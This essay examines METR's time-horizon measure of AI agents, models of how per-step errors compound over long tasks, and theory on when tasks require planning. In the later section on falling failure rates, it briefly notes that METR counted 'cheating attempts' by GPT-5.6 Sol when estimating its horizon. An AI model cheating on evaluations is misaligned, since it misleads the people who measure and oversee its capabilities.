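METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks and passes others. If it passes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to fit the lower end of the curve, and a horizon of 15 hours is hard to distinguish from one of 50. Lee notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

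In December 2025, Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that nearly all of that year's progress at the frontier fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. He thought these were too few for anyone to draw conclusions about AI timelines or about which company was ahead. One of the study's authors has explained why there were so few in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR wanted a number that people could interpret, which requires a lot of data, so the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

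Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the uncertainty somewhat, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26, so the top of the scale, where the newest models are, depends mostly on estimated times.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon itself much more than its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if every task takes people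 twice as long as METR thought, all the horizons double and the gaps between them on a logarithmic scale stay the same.

ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the short ones. This error could change the trend, and the public data can't rule it out.

The shape of the growth is also uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss reanalysed the data and found that four different curves fitted the past equally well but gave different forecasts. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a curve that bends upwards may reach it as early as mid-2028.

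### Half the time

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This gap implies that the log-odds of success fall by only about 0.4 each time task length doubles. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Some of the difference between the two models' gaps may be an artefact of a penalty that METR mistakenly included in its fitting method until March 2026.

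At a 99% success rate, the imaginary AI with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have a horizon of little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects these horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

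A 50% success rate can also reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, rather than even odds on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where an AI's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, this should have happened about 60% of the time.

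This limits how much retrying helps. If each attempt were a coin toss, three attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed third, the chance is about 63%. Retrying also helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Even a low success rate can be very useful for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, but a conference organiser gets only one attempt.

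Moss makes the more technical complaint that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an AI that does well on the typical one may still fail at many others. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis seems to count against an error that large. One of their models allows for this variation, and for the strongest AIs it produces nearly the same success curves as a model that doesn't.

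### What makes a task take long

A task may take a person eight hours because it contains hundreds of connected decisions. But it may also take that long for reasons that have little to do with planning, such as having a lot to type or having to learn an unfamiliar library first.

The people METR hires and times come to each task with little or no background, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code could finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR acknowledges this and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's normal work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

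METR observes that AI agents usually need fewer actions than people, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A task that involves a lot of reading and typing may therefore take a person a long time but an AI only a handful of steps. METR responds that human time is meant to measure how difficult a task is and doesn't have to match the AI's own steps. Its 2025 announcement did give a reason to expect human time and the number of AI steps to go together, since agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Fitting a logistic curve can't show whether failures simply accumulate at a constant rate, which is a separate question. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and a constant-rate one to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and the two ranked the models in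 much the same way.

On METR's own tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AIs well. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' results alone, then compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. But Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak link in tasks about understanding videos, and that another group found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work.

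Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published the closest look at this relationship in October 2026. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced the assumption with

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI number $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. If $f$ is a straight line, the model is METR's curve with one slope for all AIs. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ be any smooth function that never decreases, and estimated it from all the AIs together. In a second model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so that two one-hour tasks could differ, and let related tasks share part of the difference.

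To check that the new models' extra freedom didn't just let them fit noise, the researchers divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both new models predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to be sure of.

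The estimated $f$ is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly any harder for AI than one that takes them 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two gains look the same on METR's plot. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had one of about 40. Most of that tenfold gain was in the flat range. The next tenfold gain, to nearly 7 hours, was probably a bigger achievement, so the plot may understate recent progress relative to earlier progress.

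The flat stretch is also evidence against treating human working time as the horizon. If working time were the horizon, and a longer horizon made tasks harder, half-hour tasks should have been clearly harder than two-minute ones. Something else must determine which tasks in that range an AI can do.

METR's plot seems to be a good record of general ability at these tasks, even where its values in minutes are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores $\alpha_j$ for the leading AIs and plotted them, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons, closer than their own corrected horizons did. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the line should stay straight for tasks beyond about 30 hours, the longest now available.

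Human working time also can't be measured for tasks that no one has completed. METR's method uses the times of successful human attempts, and no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the time a proof would take a human can only be guessed. As AI systems take on more work that no person has managed, human hours become less useful for measuring them.

### Tasks that forgive mistakes

Witkin's main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. He takes much of his evidence from the original study, which lists several ways the tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement about what a good answer is. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for mistakes.

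METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs, and it found that agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR defends the self-contained design as fairer, since neither the AI nor the contractor has an advantage from knowing the background. It doesn't claim that the horizon in software carries over to other work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

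Forgiveness is probably the most important of these differences for planning. If a failed attempt does no harm, an agent can try one approach, read the error message and try another. A person might plan the same work carefully because each wrong turn takes an hour, while an AI that works several times as fast has time for many wrong turns. Both may finish, and the score doesn't show which of them planned ahead. By contrast, a conference organiser who signs a lease for the wrong week can't undo the mistake. Limited resources have a similar effect, because money spent on a famous speaker can't be spent on the venue.

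Barak and Edelman would also count all of METR's original tasks as isolated, since a program can grade each product as soon as it is finished. A 16-hour horizon is strong evidence that AI can stay on track through a long piece of connected work when the goal is clear and errors do little harm. It doesn't contradict their claim about strategies that nobody can assess in advance.

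## The view that a long task is a chain of short ones

METR's results show that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a long task has more steps than a short one but of the same kind, and every step has to go right. On this view, an AI that can email a speaker and book a room has all the abilities it needs to organise a conference, and lacks only the reliability to do hundreds of such things in a row.

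If this view is correct, AI systems only need to get more accurate at short tasks to do longer ones, and don't need a separate ability to plan.

### How errors multiply

Let $p$ be the probability that a system gets a step right, whatever happened before, and suppose that it can't repair mistakes. It then gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the system can do at that rate:

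$$p^n = s \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the system has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. For an 80% chance of finishing, the two lengths fall to 22 and 223 steps.

When $p$ is close to 1, the task length that a model has even odds of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model that improves from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5% and 99.75%, gains less each time on a test of single steps, but the length of the tasks it can finish doubles each time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. By the same arithmetic, METR's horizons could grow exponentially without the models acquiring any new kind of ability.

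Sinha and colleagues use the formula's assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption that accuracy stays the same throughout a task.

### A half-life for agents

To apply the formula, one needs to know how many steps a task has, and nobody has counted them for METR's tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

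$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, except that it runs on human working time rather than on the clock. It makes no difference whether one sees an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

This explains why an agent that can do one day's work may still fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

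The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has about a 51% chance of completing all three, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach any given length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%.

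Ord drew this curve over METR's early data and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, so the second was about a quarter of the first. Ord considered that ratio close enough given the noise.

GPT-5 fits Ord's model less well. METR's original estimates of its time horizon were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025). From the 50% figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. But a reply in the same thread gives a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, so these two figures alone are not enough to rule out the model.

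### A failure rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's model. If $k$ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has worked without failing, and if $k$ is above 1, it becomes more likely to fail.

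Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model and for the humans METR had timed. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026, because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better.

Ord puts $k$ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 6% of the time. With $k$ at 0.6 it would succeed about 20% of the time, and with the human value about 31%. On tasks shorter than the horizon, a lower $k$ reduces the success rate. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, the agent would succeed 84% of the time with a constant failure rate, 74% with $k$ at 0.6, and 66% with the human value.

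The table below compares both curves with METR's 80% horizons, in minutes. The newer figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file, and the GPT-5 figures are the original ones. Each prediction uses only the model's 50% horizon and $k$.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% predicted, constant rate | 80% predicted, $k = 0.6$ | 80% from METR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
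| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 21 | 25 (8–65) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 95 | 44 | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 354 | 114 | 54 | 66 (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 342 | 110 | 52 | 54 (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 384 | 124 | 58 | 90 (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 720 | 232 | 109 | 70 (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 1,044 | 336 | 158 | 186 (96–402) |

The constant rate overestimates the 80% horizon of all seven models, and its prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 is far outside METR's interval. A $k$ of 0.6 predicts all seven more accurately. These results are weaker support than seven independent tests would be, because the models attempted many of the same tasks and METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve.

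Results from later models don't yet settle the matter. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust and published no 80% figure to compare them with.

Predictions for very high reliability are much less certain. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon under Hamilton's curve is one-twentieth as long as under METR's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to distinguish the two curves at failure rates near 0.01%.

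### What the falling rate can mean

Hamilton suggests that people are better than AI systems at correcting their errors, since someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. He also found no link between a model's size and its $k$. Newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but their failure rates don't fall more steeply as the task goes on.

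However, both curves compare success across different tasks, not between early and late points in the same run. Hamilton points out that METR's longer tasks are generally also harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even when it is constant within every task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. It will complete about 72% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that 72% would imply a success rate of about 4% on ten-hour tasks. But the agent completes 25% of the ten-hour tasks, nearly all from the easier half, even though its failure rate on any given task stays constant over time. The human curve has the same problem, because it combines people of different ability.

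The chain view can therefore still hold for single tasks if tasks vary in difficulty, but this doesn't show that the failures are random slips. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours are evidence that many aren't. If Ord's half-life applied to each of these tasks, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% to 7% of the time, but METR found this on about two-thirds of them.

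This pattern could also arise if the steps differ in kind. A task might contain a step that the model can't do at all, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. Average success across many tasks would then decline with length much as the formula predicts. But retrying or taking more care over the other steps wouldn't help. The model would have to learn the missing skill, which is not the remedy the chain view proposes.

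### Giving the model the plan

METR's tasks require agents to work out what to do and to do it. Sinha and colleagues test only the second part, using a task in which the model looks up words in a dictionary it is given and keeps a running total of their numbers.

The main experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. Larger models lasted for many more turns. This is surprising because larger models are usually thought to do better by knowing more, and this task required no extra knowledge. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell far short of the 69 turns it would have lasted at a constant accuracy of 99%, because accuracy on single turns dropped as the run went on.

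Part of the drop came from the models' own earlier mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. Models of more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect up to turn 100 when the record of their past answers was correct, but did worse as the share of errors planted in it rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a list full of errors may be another error.

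Deleting earlier answers from the context reduced the effect, but telling models to check their work didn't remove it. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, perhaps because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation.

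In another experiment, they put many words into a single request and measured how many a model could handle while still giving the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

By the simple formula, Gemini's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.81% per word and GPT-5's to about 99.99%. A benchmark of single additions would barely show the difference, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini could. This is good evidence that small differences in accuracy can matter enormously. However, these are 2025 models, and the task suits the chain view unusually well. A model can add the numbers in any order, and none of its choices affect which words come next. Sinha and colleagues call success on the task necessary but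 not sufficient for long work in the real world. In real-world work, the number of steps and the difficulty of each depend on the plan.

### Puzzles that grow

Random slips may also explain why reasoning models failed on longer puzzles in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which attributed the failures to a limit in the models' reasoning. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model that follows the correct procedure but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping on each move would solve the puzzle about 77% of the time with eight disks (255 moves), 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph this would look like a sudden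 collapse in ability, even though the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first.

The arithmetic shows that slips could produce such a collapse, but it does not establish that they did. One could distinguish slips from an incomplete grasp of the procedure by looking at where the first errors occur. Random slips should be spread over all the moves, whereas a gap in understanding should produce errors at the same kind of move each time. One could also ask the model for a short program that prints the moves. If the program works for any number of disks, the model has the procedure, and its failure to write out thousands of moves itself is a failure of execution.

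### Changing only the length

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests how task length affects training. Its experiments used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. The researchers built versions of a task that required the same reasoning and the same rule for choosing an action, but differed in how many actions they needed. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable.

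The chain arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose an untrained agent chooses the right action 80% of the time. It will finish a ten-step task in about 11% of attempts, so a batch of eight attempts has a 60% chance of including at least one success. On a fifty-step task it will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. Training commonly compares each attempt's score with the group average, so if all eight attempts fail, they all have the average score and the agent learns nothing from them. The study attributes the instability both to the difficulty of finding a success and to the problem of assigning credit to individual actions.

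Training became more stable and results improved when the researchers shortened the task, either by giving the agent larger actions that each bundled several steps or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on the shorter versions often completed longer ones without further training.

That last finding supports the chain view, since an agent that had learned the rule on short tasks could keep applying it. But the study also shows that a long task can be harder to learn than a short one even when it is no harder to understand. An AI's poor performance on long tasks may therefore reflect how its developers trained it. The agents also didn't have to find a good way to divide the task, because a person supplied the subgoals or the larger actions.

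### Other reasons why long tasks are hard

Random slips are one of at least five plausible explanations for failure on long tasks. Another is that a long run takes a model into situations unlike those in its training data, just as a self-driving car trained to copy human drivers can drift into positions those drivers were never in. Self-conditioning fits this explanation too, because the unfamiliar situation may be a record full of the model's own mistakes.

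Long tasks also tend to be less well defined. "Translate this page" leaves little to interpret, but "build the preliminary program" requires someone to decide what would make a good program. If models are worse at judging what makes a good result than people who are equally good at the individual steps, they will do worse on long tasks even if they make no mistakes in those steps.

Or long tasks may demand more specialised knowledge. The way METR chooses tasks could cause this, because work that people can't easily split up is often in a specialised field, such as cryptography. The need for specialised knowledge is a less likely explanation for METR's own results, since models have extensive knowledge of the fields it tests, but it could matter in jobs where much of the knowledge isn't written down.

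The remaining possibility is that long tasks also require managing time and resources. A person with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide how long to spend on each idea and when to give one up. Models often misjudge how long their own work takes or persist with a failing approach. Managing time and resources is closer to planning than to execution, and a model could get every command right and still run out of time.

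These explanations can all be partly true, and a constant failure rate can't account for all of them. It also doesn't easily explain differences between fields, since METR found similar exponential growth in several fields but very different horizons. The chain view can allow for this by giving each field its own accuracy per step, but then the differences are explained by accuracy rather than length.

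A field in which length hardly matters is a bigger problem for this view. If $p$ is constant and mistakes are final, doubling the number of steps always more than doubles the odds of failure, because it multiplies them by $1 + p^{-n}$. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks was 0.6, so doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.8. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models, because a time horizon would then mean little. Such a result doesn't refute the formula, because human minutes aren't steps, but it does show that the number of steps can't be inferred from how long a person takes.

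### When mistakes can be undone

Multiplying per-step success rates depends most heavily on the assumption that every mistake is final. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but immediately notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, so the agent has an even chance of completing a 693-step task, compared with a 69-step task if it fixed none of its errors.

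Checks along the way can help even more. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. Suppose the task is divided into ten equal parts, each ending with a reliable test, and the agent can try each part up to three times. It gets a part right on a given attempt about 90% of the time, fails all three attempts about once in 1,100, and completes the whole task 99% of the time. This requires a test that catches the errors and a way to restart the part without harm, both of which are often available in software.

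If an agent can return to the right track at any time, success need not decline towards zero at all. Let $a$ be the chance that a step takes it off track and $b$ the chance, at each later step, that it gets back. Over a long run, the probability of being on track settles at

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 20%, this is about 95%, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. Without recovery, the agent would complete a thousand steps about four times in 100,000 attempts.

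Ord originally took the constant failure rate as a sign that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The falling rate may mean they recover better than he thought, but the mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it. In the running-total task, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a failure, even if the model later returned to the correct total.

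The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows which mistakes the agent can find and undo. A conference organiser who sends a thousand emails can correct a mistake in one of them with an apology. But signing the venue lease is a single step, and if the date on it is wrong, doing everything else correctly won't save the conference.

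## The view that planning begins where choices depend on each other

A wrong date on the venue lease does so much damage because the fee, the speakers and the catering all depend on it. On the fourth view, a task requires planning because of this kind of dependence, whatever its length. The best early choice must depend on what comes later, which can be true of a task with two steps and false of one with a thousand.

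This view comes from the theory of planning and reinforcement learning. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, contrast planning with a simpler problem called a contextual bandit. In a planning problem, an action earns a reward and also affects what the agent can do next. In a contextual bandit, an action earns a reward but has no effect on the situations the agent meets afterwards. A website that picks an advertisement for each new visitor faces roughly this simpler problem. However many advertisements it shows, it does best by choosing whichever pays most at that moment.

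### Adding up the parts

Suppose a task consists of $n$ choices, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $V$ is the value of the overall result. The task is separable if

$$V(x_1,\dots,x_n) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_i$ depends on only one choice, so whoever makes that choice can ignore the others. Translating a sixty-page programme with a shared glossary is close to separable, since a better translation of page 12 adds the same value however page 40 is translated.

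Planning can come in when the value includes an interaction term, which depends on two choices at once:

$$V(x_1,x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + g(x_1,x_2)$$

Say the society has to choose a hall and a keynote speaker, and would end up with these surpluses, in thousands of dollars:

| | Local speaker | Famous speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Small hall | 4 | 2 |
| Large hall | 1 | 9 |

If the task were separable, choosing the large hall would change the society's result by the same amount whoever spoke. Instead, the society loses 3 by choosing it with the local speaker and gains 7 with the famous one. An organiser who starts with the small hall and the local speaker, and considers one change at a time, will find that either change makes the result worse, and so will stay at 4 rather than reach the 9 that both changes together would bring.

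An interaction between choices requires planning only if it changes which choice is best. If the large hall and the famous speaker together brought in only 1.5, the numbers still wouldn't add up as the separable formula requires, but the small hall would be better with either speaker. Similarly, the chance of success for the chain of independent steps is a product and not a sum, but improving any step helps however good the others are. The running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used can therefore go on for thousands of turns without requiring any planning.

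### Changing the last stage

Now suppose the choices come one after the other. Option A pays 5 now and at most 1 later, while option B pays 0 now and up to 10 later. The value of a first step, usually written $Q$, is its immediate payment plus the best that can follow:

$$Q(A) = 5 + 1 = 6 \qquad Q(B) = 0 + 10 = 10$$

An agent that takes the larger immediate payment loses 6 to 10.

This suggests testing a task by changing only its last stage and seeing whether the best first step changes. If B's later payment drops from 10 to 4, A becomes the better choice by 6 to 4, although both immediate payments stay the same. In the running-total task, by contrast, changing the last word doesn't change the right answer on the first turn. The best first step does change for the conference, because the organisers shouldn't rent a hall if the society decides that everyone will attend online.

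The change has to be plausible. Otherwise almost every task would pass, because one could always imagine a last stage that pays a million dollars to anyone who began with A.

The test also applies to the task, not to whoever performs it. Someone who has learned the rule "always take B" gets the 10 without looking ahead. To find out whether an agent looks ahead, one would have to tell the agent about the new last stage before it starts. If it still takes B when B is worth only 4, it is probably following a rule. If it switches to A, it has used information about the later stage, although it might have a rule for that case too.

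A job that Barak and Edelman count as short-term can still involve planning on this view. They count designing a bridge as short-term because engineers can check the design. But if the bridge has to carry trains as well as cars, it may need different foundations, so designing it involves planning.

### When one goal undoes another

AI researchers studied this kind of dependence with toy blocks in the early 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. A program may move one block at a time and has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious approach is to treat the two placements as separate goals and achieve them in turn.

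If the program tries to put A on B first, it moves C to the table and places A on B. It then has to take A off again, because B can't move while A is on top of it. If it puts B on C first, that takes one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the program has to take the pile apart to reach it. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The program has to start on the first goal, switch to the second, and then return to the first. This puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman.

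Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if one can achieve them in some order without having to undo an earlier one. He points out that the trouble with the blocks comes from how people divide the goal. If they add "C on the table" as the first subgoal, the program can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything.

The lecture slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* define an easier case in which every partial plan for one goal can be extended into a plan for both. Whether the subgoals meet this condition also depends on which plans the program searches. A program that fixes the full order of moves for "A on B" before addressing the other goal gets stuck, but one that leaves the order open can insert "B on C" in the middle.

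Rubik's Cube is harder to divide well. All the published solutions that Korf knew of disturb finished parts of the cube, at least temporarily, to fix the rest. He studied the smaller 2×2×2 version, which has 3,674,160 positions, and calculated how far each one is from the solved state. The average distance is 8.76 turns and the maximum is 11. He then tried four obvious measures of progress, such as the number of small cubes already in place. None was any use, because at almost every score the average distance stayed within about 10% of 8.76, and the positions that scored closest to the solved cube were further away than average.

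The cube therefore comes close to what Barak calls a purely long-term strategy, in which no simple measure improves along the way. Getting one turn closer to the solution would be a good subgoal, but Korf could identify such a turn only by exhaustive search. People still solve the cube, usually with memorised sequences of turns. A task can therefore have strongly interacting parts but require little planning from someone who already has a good procedure.

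### What the worst case says about ordinary work

In the formal version of such puzzles, a situation is a list of conditions that are true or false, such as "C is on A". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the list. The Sussman anomaly has 12 conditions and 18 possible moves. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists for a problem of this kind is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast method can solve every such planning problem.

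The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. One reason is that 30 conditions allow over a billion situations, and the shortest plan may pass through a great many of them. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*, study problems with one precondition and one effect per action. Even these are NP-hard, so, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can solve all of them. Their exact difficulty is still unknown.

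Bylander also shows that much of the difficulty comes from actions that make true conditions false. Without such actions, a plan never needs more actions than there are conditions. The problem can still be hard, but it is no longer PSPACE-complete on the usual assumptions. This supports the view that conflict between steps matters more than their number.

None of this shows that ordinary planning is intractable. Bylander's result is about the hardest problems one could write down, and his list of easy cases includes a slightly modified version of the blocks puzzles, because a program can always take every pile apart and build the towers from the table up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but a conference organiser doesn't need the shortest list of emails. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines a measure called width, and the time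 to solve a problem grows exponentially with its width. Many standard test problems have a small width if the goal is a single condition, so even a simple blind search can solve them quickly.

The result is not evidence that people plan better than AI, either. Bylander remarks that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so people must be either facing problems that are easier than the worst case or settling for solutions that are good enough.

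### When the reward comes late

Dependence between choices also makes planning hard to learn. Barak and Edelman's fourth claim is that in reinforcement learning, the training signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon, by which they mean the number of actions before the reward. If any action may lead to a dead end, each added step lowers the chance of reaching the reward, just as it lowers the chance of completing a chain.

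Barak and Edelman think this is why game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were a special case. Chess allows only a limited set of legal moves. A program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, while a company can't go back to last spring and launch a different product. They conclude that developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives, even if those systems later work on long tasks.

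*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives a small example of why late rewards are hard to learn from. In one task in a simulated science laboratory, an agent must first focus on a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. Focusing on the right thing is useful only if the agent goes on to move it, so its value depends on later steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to actions, rejects any universal rule for how fast training noise grows with length, because the noise also depends on how the runs vary and what the method compares them with. The nearly proportional growth that Zheng and colleagues derived may therefore not hold elsewhere.

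Wang, Du and colleagues go further and show that length alone need not make learning much harder. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that the number of attempts an agent needs must grow at least polynomially with the number of steps in each attempt. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this with an algorithm for which the number of attempts grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of steps. Lengthening each attempt from 100 steps to 10,000 raises their upper bound on the number of attempts needed less than eightfold, whereas linear growth would raise it a hundredfold.

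The algorithm manages this by reusing experience. Once the agent has seen what an action does in a situation, it can use that record to simulate other policies that take the same action there. This works only if the same situations keep coming up. The number of attempts needed still grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of possible situations, and real tasks have enormous numbers of them. The theorem also assumes that total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it limits the number of attempts, not the computing time. It refutes the idea that length itself is the obstacle, but it gives little reason to expect an agent could learn to run a company in a few hundred attempts.

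*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way around the problem, which is to train an agent to reach nearby goals and have it use the same skill to reach distant ones. It calls a policy that can do this "horizon-general". This approach seems most likely to work when the route to a distant goal passes through nearer goals that the agent can recognise, as on a road trip, and would be less help with a Rubik's Cube.

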